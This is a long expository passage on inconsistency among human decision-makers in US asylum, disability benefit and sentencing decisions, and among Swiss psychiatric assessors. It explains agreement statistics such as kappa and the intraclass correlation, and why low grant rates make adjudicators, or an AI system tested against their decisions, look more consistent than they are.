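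Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that the chance correction treats every rating as if it were random. It also quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who consider it well known that high reliability is hard to achieve when subjects are very similar.

For adjudication, both numbers in the right-hand column are informative. Only 10% of claimants would get a different result from the other officer, but no claimant was granted by both officers, which kappa reflects and some alternatives do not. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that Gwet's measure, AC1, stays close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on one result. In this example it would be 0.89. It is safest to publish the counts themselves, so that readers can see agreement on grants and on refusals separately.

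Kappa can also rise when adjudicators' grant rates differ more. Two officers who agree on 60% of claims have a kappa of 0.20 if each grants half. If one grants 70% and the other 30%, the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.31, because chance alone would produce less agreement. A higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that one group of adjudicators is more consistent than another, unless their grant rates are similar.

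For numerical judgments such as sentence lengths, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between the files:

intraclass correlation = variance between files / (variance between files + noise²)

In the table of sentences, the file averages of 40 and 60 months are each 10 months from the overall average, so the variance between files is 100 and the correlation is 100 / 221, or 0.45. If the fraud had been more trivial and the drug sale more serious, with averages of 20 and 80 months, the correlation would rise to 900 / 1,021, or 0.88, although the noise would still be 11 months. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* warns that pooling diverse cases inflates the correlation in this way. Anyone reporting the correlation for sentences should also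 give the noise in months.

The intraclass correlation also has several versions. The absolute-agreement version, used above, counts level noise. The consistency version leaves it out and gives 100 / 185, or 0.54, for the same sentences. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a gap between them reveals systematic differences between raters. If one judge always gave exactly two years more than another, the consistency version would be 1. But defendants who got the harsher judge would still serve two more years, so absolute agreement is the right version for sentencing.

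Another version measures the reliability of the average of several raters' judgments. For three judges it would be about 0.71 here, if their deviations were independent. That figure would suit a court that averaged three judges' sentences, but it would overstate the reliability of a court with one judge per case.

### Do decisions on paper resemble real ones?

Fischman lists the usual objections to studies that give several judges the same file. The judges hear no advocacy from either side, do not have to write an opinion and need not consider how the decision will affect anyone. They may also refuse to take part if they expect the results to support a reform they oppose.

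Partridge and Eldridge called part of this the "paper defendant" problem and doubted that meeting the defendant would change the amount of disagreement much. A defendant who made a good impression might receive a lower sentence from every judge, which would leave the spread about the same. Their argument is plausible for sentencing, though they did not test it. It is less convincing for asylum, where the decision may depend on whether the judge believes the applicant. A written file would understate disagreement if two judges reacted differently to the same testimony, but it would overstate disagreement if a vivid account brought them together. The objection matters least for initial disability decisions, which officials already make largely on paper.

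The lack of consequences worried Partridge and Eldridge more. They took the few unlawful sentences as a sign that judges had been less careful than in court, and thought a tough judge might find it easier to be tough when no family would suffer. They expected experience to reduce this effect, so they looked separately at eight cases involving familiar offences and at judges with more than five years on the bench. The spread of sentences was about the same. This evidence is useful but indirect, because even the experienced judges knew that nobody would go to prison.

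Using identical files can also make an audit understate disagreement. Probation officers differ in how they investigate and describe similar offenders, so in real cases judges receive different reports on similar offenders. Partridge and Eldridge thought that using one report understated disparity on balance. However, the experiment probably overstated how much the ten Brooklyn judges' final sentences differed, because it left out their usual step of consulting two colleagues before passing sentence.

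Court records can omit details that the judge saw. National Academies Press' *Determinants of Sentences* gives the example of two defendants whose cases look identical on paper, although only one showed remorse in court. A researcher working from the records could mistake a justified difference in their sentences for disparity. This mistake cannot happen in an audit, because every judge has the same information.

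### Getting several opinions on a live case

Fischman regards sentencing councils as more credible than surveys. In a council, judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender and then discuss it. Researchers can compare the recommendations if the judges record them before the discussion.

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) describes how widely sentencing councils differed across four federal courts. Brooklyn's three-judge councils worked quickly through many cases and showed little concern for consensus, while judges in Oregon had to hear from all their colleagues. Outside Brooklyn, the judges saw the probation office's recommendation before the council met, which could have made their own recommendations more similar.

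Councils may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. The Center compared sentences before and after three of the courts introduced councils, and found that disparity rose in eight of thirty comparisons, fell in seven and did not change in fifteen. None of the decreases was in Brooklyn, possibly because hearing colleagues' views without much debate made the judges more aware of their differences. The Center called its findings tentative because so few courts had councils.

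An agency could instead have two adjudicators decide a random sample of live cases without seeing each other's answers. This sometimes happens by accident in business. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that preceded the book of the same name, describes a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm and received very different quotes. The agency would need to settle in advance which decision counts. If the second adjudicator knows that their decision is only for research, they are again deciding without consequences. Choosing between the two decisions at random after both are made would avoid this, but the agency would then knowingly refuse some people whom one of its own officials had accepted.

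Appeal panels already put several judges on each case, and having them vote privately before deliberation would remove much of their influence on one another. The votes would still only show how appeal judges decide appealed cases, and Fischman cautions that both the judges and the cases may differ from those in lower courts.

None of these methods measures occasion noise, because a judge cannot hear the same live case twice as if for the first time. Court records contain real decisions, but only one per case. An audit that gives adjudicators the same file more than once can measure occasion noise, but it cannot show whether they would be as severe, or disagree with each other as much, with a real person in front of them.

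Fischman suggests combining court records with a survey of the same judges. Judges A and B grant 20% and 35% of claims, so they could disagree on anywhere from 15% to 55%. Suppose that in an audit of a sample of their claims, B grants 70% of the ones that A grants. If the same is true in court, both judges would grant 14% of all claims, A alone would grant 6%, and B alone would grant 21%, so they would disagree on 27%.

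## How much do asylum decisions depend on who decides?

Asylum adjudicators in the same American office have often differed by tens of percentage points in the share of claims they grant from people of the same nationality. Large differences remain after statistical adjustment for the claimants' circumstances. The gaps vary by court and period, and they necessarily narrow when judges refuse almost everyone, as American immigration judges did in 2026.

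### From asylum officers to the courts of appeals

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) collected decisions from four levels of the American asylum system: about 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews those judges' decisions, and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. Clerks assign claims to asylum officers at random, and immigration courts assign nearly all cases without regard to their merits. To make caseloads more alike, the study limited most comparisons to claims from fifteen countries, each with at least 500 claims in 2004 and a grant rate of at least 30% before either officers or judges. It usually compared each adjudicator with the average for the same office.

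An adjudicator counted as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the local average. In an office that grants 40% of claims, an outlier grants less than 20% or more than 60%. The share of outliers in the eight regional asylum offices ranged from 2% to 51%.

This yardstick depends partly on how generous the office is. In the office with the fewest outliers, which granted 62% of claims, an officer would have had to grant more than 93% to count as unusually generous. In the office with the most outliers, which granted 26%, the threshold was 39%. Generosity does not explain everything, because two offices with similar grant rates, 35% and 38%, had very different shares of outliers, 6% and 35% respectively.

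Some of the widest gaps between officers were in Chinese claims. One office granted 15% of these claims on average, but one of its officers refused all 273 applicants and another granted 68% of 150. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but it does inflate the number of outliers, because some officers had as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer with 25 cases and average standards would be an outlier about a quarter of the time, whereas 60% of the officers in this office were outliers.

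Immigration judges differed just as much. The table shows pairs of judges from the same court. For each pair, it gives the least and greatest disagreement that their grant rates allow under Fischman's bounds.

| Court and nationality | Stricter judge grants | More generous judge grants | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 88% | 83% to 93% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 96% | 91% to 99% |
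| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 72% to 90% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 84% | 81% to 87% |

The bounds are narrow here because the rates are so far apart. If the two Miami judges had decided the same Colombian claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. But these are extreme pairs, and Fischman estimates that two randomly chosen New York judges would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of Chinese claims in 2003.

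Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence, since nobody assigns claimants to cities at random. Atlanta granted 7% of Chinese claims and Orlando granted 76%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando would attract a much higher proportion of genuine refugees, but they could not rule out differences between the claims in the two cities.

The study could not compare members of the Board of Immigration Appeals, because the Board kept no statistics on which member had made which decision. It did show that applicants' success rate fell from 37% in 2001 to 11% in 2005, after the Attorney General moved most appeals from three-member panels to single members in 2002. The remaining panels became more favourable to applicants, but at least partly because the new rules generally allowed only panels to reverse an immigration judge, so the cases that seemed to merit reversal went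 to them.

At the last level, the federal courts of appeals can normally only send a case back for reconsideration. In 2004 and 2005, the court covering Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas did so in 1.9% of asylum cases, while the court covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin did so in 36.1%. The immigration courts in the two regions had granted asylum at similar rates, so the difference probably wasn't just due to harsher immigration court decisions in the second region.

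### Adjusting for the claimants' circumstances

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice used statistical models to compare courts and judges on more equal terms. GAO's *Significant Variation Existed in Asylum Outcomes across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2008) covers more than 198,000 decisions from 19 courts between 1994 and 2007, and adjusts for characteristics such as nationality, legal representation, dependants and whether the person had applied within a year of arrival. Among applicants who had first gone to an asylum officer, the odds of winning were still 12 times as high in San Francisco as in Atlanta. Because the multiple applies to odds rather than percentages, a 10% chance in Atlanta would correspond to a 57% chance in San Francisco.

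Judges within a court also differed after adjustment. In 14 of the 19 courts, these applicants were at least four times as likely to win asylum with the most generous judge as with the strictest. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the typical difference between judges, and chance widens the gap further because some judges had only about 50 cases.

GAO's *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016) has a better summary. It estimates the chance that an applicant with average characteristics would be granted asylum before different judges, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The estimates below are for May 2007 to September 2014. An affirmative claim is one the applicant first made to an asylum officer, and a defensive claim is one first raised in court as a defence against deportation.

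| Type of claim | Chance in different courts | Chance before different judges |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 19% to 48% | 13% to 60% |
| Defensive | 18% to 56% | 11% to 68% |

The judge mattered more in the period covered by the table than in the mid-1990s. The range across judges in the table is 47 percentage points for affirmative claims and 57 for defensive ones, compared with 29 and 22 between October 1994 and March 1997.

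GAO could not adjust for the merits of the claims because the courts' database, which exists to manage workloads, does not record what kind of persecution an applicant feared or whether the judge believed the account. The adjusted ranges may therefore partly reflect real differences between claims.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the law. GAO interviewed judges in twelve courts, and judges in six of those courts cited the discretion the law gives them. For example, one judge may require documents to back up credible testimony, while another may accept the testimony alone.

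The two GAO reports also define the grant rate differently. The 2008 report divides grants by the total of grants and denials. The 2016 report divides them by all completed applications, including those the applicant withdrew or abandoned and those the judge closed without ruling on the merits. If 100 applications end in 30 grants, 30 denials and 40 other outcomes, the grant rate is 50% by the first definition and 30% by the second. A difference between the two reports' grant rates could therefore come from the definitions rather than from a change in how judges decide.

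### Influences that should not matter

Court records cannot show occasion noise directly, but researchers can check whether decisions vary with things unrelated to the claim. In a 2016 study, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue tested whether a judge's previous decision helps to predict the next one. It should not if cases come up in an order unrelated to their merits. But it might if judges are prone to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the opposite is due. People who make up a sequence of coin flips tend to switch between heads and tails too often, and a judge with the same intuition might look for a reason to refuse a claim after granting one.

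Chen, in *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?*, estimates that the effect reverses up to 5% of decisions. Even 5% is small compared with the disagreement between New York judges, but this is only one source of occasion noise, and the total could be larger. Chen also reports that judges grant asylum more often before lunch than after it, in data on about a million decisions, and less often when the weather is very hot or cold. Scheduling might explain the lunchtime pattern if courts hear different kinds of cases at different hours. It is a less plausible explanation for the weather effect, because courts set hearing dates long in advance.

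The evidence on whether judges' politics affect asylum decisions is mixed. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared appeal judges by the party of the president who appointed them. In the Third Circuit, one of the regional courts of appeals, Republican and Democratic appointees both voted to send back 12% of asylum cases. In the Sixth Circuit, Republican appointees voted to send back 9.3% and Democratic appointees 14.6%, but these figures came from a small number of votes. For the period from 2007, GAO found no statistically distinguishable difference between immigration judges appointed under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama.

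### Evidence from Canada

Norris's study of Canada's Federal Court and the estimates for Swiss asylum panels indicate that decisions depend on the judge in those countries too, not only in the United States. The legal scholar Sean Rehaag's "Luck of the Draw" studies also found large differences between judges of the Canadian court.

Canada has since changed who decides some of these claims. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) examines a March 2026 law that bars people from the refugee tribunal if they claim more than a year after first entering the country. An immigration officer typically decides their cases on paper instead, with no guaranteed hearing and no appeal on the merits. Rehaag used AI tools, with human checks, to extract information from nearly 29,000 published decisions, and found that about one claimant in nine had claimed late. Among late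 claimants, those who feared persecution over gender or sexual orientation were more likely than others to have a refusal overturned on review. Estimates of how often Federal Court judges disagree do not show how consistently officers will decide these claims, and there will be fewer second decisions to compare with the first.

### The American courts in 2025 and 2026

Gaps between American immigration judges have narrowed and widened over the years. TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* found that disparities had fallen in ten of the fifteen busiest districts after the government announced reforms in 2006. TRAC's later *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found that a typical applicant's chance of asylum could range from 15% to 71% depending on the judge. In Newark, the six judges' grant rates ranged from 1.4% to 84.3%.

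Grant rates then fell sharply. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges granted 38.2% of claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, while success rates still varied widely from judge to judge. By June 2026, judges were granting 5.5% of claims, denying 94.1%, and giving some other form of protection in the remaining 0.4%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026) puts the denial rate in June 2024 at 50%.

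Turnover among judges is part of the explanation. In fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were dismissed or resigned, equal to 38% of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. An average of 5% left each year under President Biden. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 43% were serving before President Trump returned to office.

Judges who stayed on the bench also became more likely to deny asylum. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. An estimate of a judge's severity based on 2021 decisions would therefore often be badly wrong by 2026.

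The claims and the law had also changed, so the 94% does not measure judges' severity alone. Asylumist, an immigration lawyer's blog, attributes much of the rise to two sets of rules that let judges refuse asylum, without a hearing on the merits, to many people who arrived at the Mexican border. The blog also mentions that weak claims from earlier arrivals were now reaching their final hearings. The lawyer has no data that separate refusals under these rules from the rest, but thinks that people the rules don't cover probably have a much better chance than the overall figures suggest.

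### Why a court that refuses nearly everyone looks consistent

A fall in grant rates limits how much judges can disagree. Two judges who each grant half of claims could disagree on every claim, but two who each grant 6% can disagree on at most 12%, even if they grant entirely different claims.

| Share that each judge grants | Disagreement if both choose by lottery | Greatest possible disagreement |
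|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 12% |
| 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The average disagreement rate across all pairs of judges in a large court has a lower maximum than the rate for a single pair. If the judges grant a share g of claims on average, the maximum is about 2g(1 − g), which is 50% at a grant rate of 50% and about 10% at the 5.5% grant rate of June 2026. If all the country's judges had been deciding claims from one common pool that month, two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on no more than about 10% of claims, even if every judge had granted claims at random. This limit is far below New York's minimum in 2003.

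None of this shows whether the decisions are right. Suppose the law requires judges to grant 30 of every 100 claims. Two judges who each grant only 6 must agree on at least 88 claims, but each wrongly refuses at least 24 people. If the law instead requires 6 grants, the same two judges could be right every time, with the same rate of agreement as before.

Even when judges rarely disagree overall, the outcome for people with the strongest claims can also depend heavily on which judge they get. Suppose two judges decide the same 100 claims and each grants 6, but only 3 of those are the same. They disagree on only 6% of the claims, yet each would reject half the people the other accepts.

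GAO found that judges in the same city granted affirmative asylum claims at different rates between 2007 and 2014, ranging from 0% to 17% in Miami and from 23% to 83% in New York. Because no Miami judge granted more than 17%, rates there could differ by at most 17 percentage points, so the narrower range is weak evidence that Miami's judges decided more alike.

The same arithmetic can distort more elaborate measures. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) analysed nearly six million immigration court proceedings. They scored each judge on how often other judges had reached the same result in similar cases, meaning cases from the same court, nationality and five-year period. The average score was 0.79. But only 12.9% of applications in the data succeeded, so a lottery that gave every application a 12.9% chance would have produced an average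 score of about 0.78.

The score also tends to be higher for judges who refuse more claims. Where 12.9% of claims succeed, a judge who refuses every claim matches about 87% of colleagues' decisions, compared with about 13% for a judge who grants every claim. Raman and colleagues found that judges with higher consistency scores tended to have lower grant rates (correlation −0.82). They recognise that the score does not show how a case ought to have been decided.

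Raman and colleagues' measure of partisanship has a similar problem. It is the share of similar cases that went the other way in a different political climate, which they define by the president's party and the state's last presidential vote. In a court that refuses most claims, any grant will score high and any refusal low, even if politics had no influence. They report that partisanship and consistency together account for 58.5% of the variation in decisions. However, they acknowledge that they calculated both scores from the same decisions they used the scores to predict, so the percentage cannot show how much of the variation politics caused.

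Low grant rates would also make an AI system look more accurate than it is if an agency tested it by comparing its answers with judges' decisions. A program that refused every claim would have matched 94% of the outcomes in June 2026. Low grant rates can make AI models look more consistent with one another, too. Two models that disagreed on 10% of claims would look very consistent beside New York's judges in 2003. But if each model granted only 5.5% of claims, they could disagree on at most 11%.

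An asylum baseline therefore has to state its court, period and grant rate, including how it counts claims that end without a ruling. A difference in period alone can make a comparison misleading. TRAC's *Judge Kiera Parikh* (2026) reports that a Houston judge who took up the post in March 2026 had granted asylum in none of 152 claims. It compares the judge's denial rate of 98.7% with a national rate of 62.9%, a gap of 36 points. But the national figure goes back to October 2020, and the gap is less than 5 points when the judge's rate is compared with the national rate for June 2026. The people before this judge were also more likely to have no lawyer (45%, compared with 19% nationally).

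## How much do disability benefit decisions depend on who decides?

A strict American disability appeals judge would allow about 42% of typical claims, and a generous one about 88%. The examiner who makes the first decision has less influence on the final result, because many refused claimants appeal and win. Doctors who assess the same claimant often disagree widely about how much work the person could do.

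### Where variation enters a claim

If a state examiner denies a Social Security disability claim, the claimant can request reconsideration and then a hearing before an administrative law judge. After that, the claimant can appeal to the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts.

Examiners and judges work through the same five questions in order and stop as soon as an answer settles the claim. The table shows at which question they stopped, combining figures for disability insurance applicants from *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) with figures for adult hearings from *Social Security Disability* (GAO, 2017).

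| Question | Examiners' decisions, 2005–2006 | Judges' decisions, 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the claimant earning too much? | Local office decides | 1% |
| 2. Is the impairment severe and lasting? | 17% | 2% |
| 3. Is it on the agency's list, or equivalent to something on it? | 14% | 12% |
| 4. Can the claimant still do a past job? | 24% | 11% |
| 5. Can the claimant do any other work? | 45% | 73% |

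The first question has a numerical answer and the third refers to a published list. The last two depend on the claimant's "residual functional capacity", meaning the most the person can still do despite the impairment. No test result determines this capacity, and 84% of judges' decisions depended on it.

Because judges can take new evidence, a judge who allows a claim that an examiner refused has not necessarily disagreed about the same material.

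Later review does little to reduce the differences between judges' decisions. According to Maestas and colleagues, fewer than 5% of claims reached the Appeals Council. Claimants who win have no reason to appeal, so the Council mostly reviews denials. The agency only began reviewing a random sample of judges' allowances in 2011.

### The judges

GAO analysed about 3.3 million decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. The Social Security Administration assigns hearings to judges in rotation within each office, and GAO left out types of case that are assigned differently. GAO adjusted for factors including the claimant's age, education, impairment and work history, the hearing office and year, and whether the claimant had a representative.

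The allowance rates of judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles were 55 percentage points apart before adjustment and 46 points apart after it, at 42% and 88%. Hearing offices differed by only 19 points. If a judge at the 5th percentile and one at the 95th decided the same typical claims, Fischman's bounds imply that they would disagree on between 46% and 70% of them.

Most pairs of judges are closer together than that. The spread in GAO's model implies that two randomly chosen judges differ by about 16 percentage points on average, and that average inconsistency is between 16% and 43%. The corresponding bounds for Chinese asylum claims in New York in 2003 were 28.8% and 51.7%. The two ranges overlap, so these figures cannot show which group of judges was more consistent.

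GAO had no measure of how severe each impairment was or how much the claimant could still do. Rotation should spread severe cases evenly among judges, so this is a smaller problem than in a comparison between cities. Some of the adjustments are also questionable, because a judge leaning towards one result may be more likely to call an expert witness. The gap was 48 points when GAO dropped representation and expert testimony from the model, so including them hardly changes the result.

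The gap narrowed from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, which officials attributed to better training, more quality reviews and public scrutiny after a fraud case. GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant. Percentage points may understate the change, because the generous judge allowed 93% of typical claims in 2007, leaving little room for a wider gap. In 2015 the generous judge allowed 82% and the strict judge 37%. The generous judge's odds of allowing a claim were about 18 times the strict judge's in 2007 and about 8 times in 2015. The odds are a better measure of whether judges' standards converged, while the percentage-point gap is a measure of how many claimants were affected.

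More recent figures are unadjusted. The Social Security Administration publishes each judge's totals, for example in *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025*, which covers the eleven months to late August 2025. Chronicle Legal, which compiles these data, puts the average allowance rate for the twelve months to July 2026 at 57.6%, with individual judges ranging from 8.6% to 98.2%. This range is not directly comparable with GAO's much narrower one, because it runs from the lowest judge to the highest and mixes offices with different claimants. It therefore cannot be used to tell whether judges have grown further apart since 2015.

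### The first examiner

Maestas and colleagues studied about 2.2 million applications that some 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Managers at twelve state offices told them that a computer assigned nearly every new claim to the next available examiner. The main exceptions, which the researchers adjusted for, were claims involving terminal illnesses and, in some offices, types of impairment reserved for trainees.

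The examiners allowed 36% of claims on average. Their rates ranged from 17% to 64%, excluding the most extreme 1% at each end. An applicant whose examiner's rate was 10 percentage points higher was 2.3 points more likely to be receiving benefits four to six years later. If that relationship holds all the way from an examiner who refuses everyone to one who allows everyone, the final result depends on the examiner for 23% of applicants. Another 57% would get benefits whoever the examiner was, and 20% never would.

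The 23% compares the most extreme examiners imaginable, so it is not the rate at which examiners generally disagree. A few real examiners came close to those extremes, but most were near the average for their office. Without the top and bottom 1% of examiners, the figure falls to about 11%. If every claim went to an average examiner instead, only 2% of applicants would get a different final result. By the same arithmetic, two examiners chosen at random would produce different final results for 2 or 3 of every 100 applicants.

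All of these figures depend on the assumption that examiners rank claims in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. Maestas and colleagues found that examiners who were generous with one type of impairment tended to be generous with others, which is consistent with this assumption. But Sigstad's work on appeal judges showed that data can pass this kind of test even when the usually stricter judge is often the more lenient one in a particular case. If the same is true of examiners, more applicants' results depend on the examiner than these estimates suggest.

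Appeals reduce the share of applicants whose result depends on the examiner from 60% at the initial decision to 23% at the final outcome. Nearly half of the applicants who were refused at first eventually received benefits, as did about three-quarters of those who pursued the claim to a hearing or reapplied. However, about a third of refused applicants did not appeal as far as a judge. In 2006 an initial decision took 131 days on average, while claims that went to a judge took 811 days in total, so two applicants with the same final result may have waited very different lengths of time.

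Because examiners were assigned by chance, the study could also measure how an award affects applicants whose result depends on the examiner. Their employment rate two years after the decision would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits. The effect ranged from zero for those with the most severe impairments to about 50 points for those with the least severe.

"Employment" here means earning more than $1,000 in a year, which is far less than a person needs to live on. If these applicants had been refused benefits, the share earning enough to count as doing substantial work under the programme's rules would have been 19 percentage points higher, and average earnings would have risen by only $3,781 a year. Some could have worked, but most would still not have earned enough to disqualify themselves, so these results do not show that the generous examiners were wrong. Younger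 people, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented among these applicants.

### Doctors who assess the same person

*Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (Barth and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries that tested how far assessors disagree about the same claimant's capacity for work. In the 16 studies set in insurance systems, where assessors had to take legal criteria into account, the median reliability was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the seven research studies, which left out the legal criteria, it was 0.76.

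The legal criteria may explain part of that difference, but the two groups of studies also differed in their claimants and methods. Reliability was higher when assessors used a standardised instrument. Six of the 16 insurance studies probably do not generalise to real assessments, and some used actors or short written descriptions instead of claimants.

Low reliability can mean that a claimant's result depends on which psychiatrist assesses them. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 23 psychiatrists assessed a hypothetical person with recurrent moderate depression from the same records and video. Eight found no loss of work capacity, ten found a partial loss, and four found that the person could not work at all.

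The two RELY studies tested whether training would help psychiatrists agree, using real claimants in Switzerland. Swiss psychiatrists rate a claimant's remaining work capacity from 0% to 100%, and the rating largely determines the benefit. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019), one psychiatrist interviewed each claimant about their work and its demands. Three others then watched a video of the interview and independently gave their own ratings.

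Government reforms delayed the first study, so psychiatrists made their ratings, on average, more than a year after a short training course. In the second study, psychiatrists had twice as many hours of training and made their ratings about six weeks after it. The results below are for work capacity in a suitable alternative job.

| | RELY 1: limited training | RELY 2: intensive training |
|---|---|---|
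| Psychiatrists | 19 | 35 |
| Claimants | 30 | 40 |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Pairs of ratings within 20 points | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| Noise, in points of work capacity | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claimants rated both 0% and 100% | 5 | 0 |

The columns come from separate studies, and most of the psychiatrists in the second study were new. Fifteen of its 40 claimants appeared in videos made for the first study, and training was not randomly assigned. The improvement is therefore only suggestive evidence that training helps.

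Even the better results fell short of what people in the system said they would accept. An earlier survey, which did not include claimants, asked more than 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurance staff how far apart two assessments of the same person could reasonably be. The median answer was 10 points among insurers, 15 among lawyers and judges, and 20 among psychiatrists. Kunz and colleagues used looser limits of 20 points for insurers, lawyers and judges, and 25 for psychiatrists. Three-quarters of each group would not have accepted a larger gap.

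The amount of noise determines how far apart two ratings will usually be. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 95% of pairs will differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × noise

With noise of 19.4 points, that is 54 points. Reducing it to 25 would require noise of at most 9 points, less than half the psychiatrists' level after intensive training.

Differences in psychiatrists' overall strictness accounted for only about 15% of the noise variance in each study. In the first study, the variance from these differences (level noise) was 88, and the remaining variance, which combines pattern noise and occasion noise, was 515. In the second study, the figures were 50 and 328. An agency that compared only its assessors' average ratings would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

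Training also did not make the psychiatrists better at telling claimants apart, since the intraclass correlation hardly changed. Their ratings of the same claimant became more alike, but so did their ratings of different claimants, because they called fewer people fully able or fully unable to work. Assessors or an AI system could reduce noise by giving everybody a middling score.

The psychiatrists were fairly sure of their own ratings, with average certainty above 7 out of 10 in both studies, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether a colleague would agree.

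The 2026 analysis examined the steps before the final rating, in which psychiatrists had scored thirteen abilities, such as endurance and flexibility, from 0 (no limitation) to 4 (complete disability). Among claimants with the same average score of 1, the final ratings of work capacity ranged from 5% to 100%. Some of that range may be justified, because an average can hide one disabling problem among twelve trivial ones. But the psychiatrists also disagreed about the abilities themselves, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.26 for alternative work.

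### The vocational grid

In 1978, the Social Security Administration adopted the medical-vocational guidelines, usually called the grid, to make disability decisions more uniform. Until then, it had relied heavily on vocational experts, who testified case by case about available jobs, to decide whether a claimant could do other work. When the Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), it noted criticism that similar claimants had been treated inconsistently.

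The grid is a set of tables for the fifth question. An adjudicator first decides whether the claimant can manage sedentary, light or medium work, and then finds the table row that matches the claimant's age, education and work experience. Each row gives a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". For example, a person who can do light work but has limited education and only unskilled experience is found not disabled at 54 but disabled at 55.

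This settled how much age, education and experience should count, and whether enough suitable jobs exist. It also created new differences, because a birthday can change the decision without changing the person's ability to work. The agency allows some flexibility for people just short of an age limit, but any rule simple enough to apply uniformly will treat some similar people differently and overlook real differences between others.

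Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar, analysed this kind of trade-off in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983). He described three ideals for a disability programme: officials apply a central policy accurately and cheaply, professionals use their judgment to help each client, and an independent judge hears each person out and decides what they deserve. Each ideal is attractive, but pursuing one tends to make the others harder to achieve. The grid serves the first ideal, so claimants get somewhat less individual attention than they would under the other two.

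The grid left the hardest judgment to the adjudicator, who still has to decide how much the claimant can do before choosing a table. Two judges who disagree about whether someone can manage light work may both apply the grid correctly and reach opposite results. The tables also concern physical strength, so they are only guidance when the main limitation is something else, such as depression. In GAO's data, vocational experts still testified at 85% of hearings.

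Judges have continued to differ widely in the decisions that the grid was meant to make uniform. When GAO looked only at claims that reached the fourth or fifth question, it found that the strict judge allowed 39% of typical claims and the generous judge 88%. The gap might have been wider without the grid, but GAO's figures begin almost thirty years after the grid was adopted, so they cannot show how much it helped.

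## How much do sentencing and bail decisions depend on the judge?

Just before US federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, two typical judges in the same courthouse gave average prison sentences about 17% apart. The gap fell to about 11% while the guidelines were binding. The spread between judges roughly doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Comparing averages misses much of the disagreement about individual defendants, which is easier to see when judges decide sentences from the same case file.

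### Two audits of federal judges

In 16 of the 20 representative cases in the 1974 experiment, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. For a theft of goods from interstate commerce, sentences ranged from seven and a half years in prison to four years on probation. When Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five most severe and the five most lenient sentences in each case, judges still disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20. Parole could shorten a long prison term but not undo the decision to imprison.

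Few of these differences came from judges who were always harsh or always lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges by severity in each of thirteen cases. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the midpoint of 25.5, yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient.

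Ten cases had two versions, and the differences between versions did not explain the disagreement either. In two of these cases, only half the judges received a probation officer's recommendation, and it did not bring their sentences significantly closer together. With so few judges, however, the test could usually detect only differences of around 40 percentage points between the two groups.

Some of the spread may have come from different assumptions about parole. A judge who wanted an offender to serve four years and expected release after a third of the sentence would have to impose twelve years. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a researcher who reanalysed the 1974 data and attributed much of the apparent difference to such assumptions.

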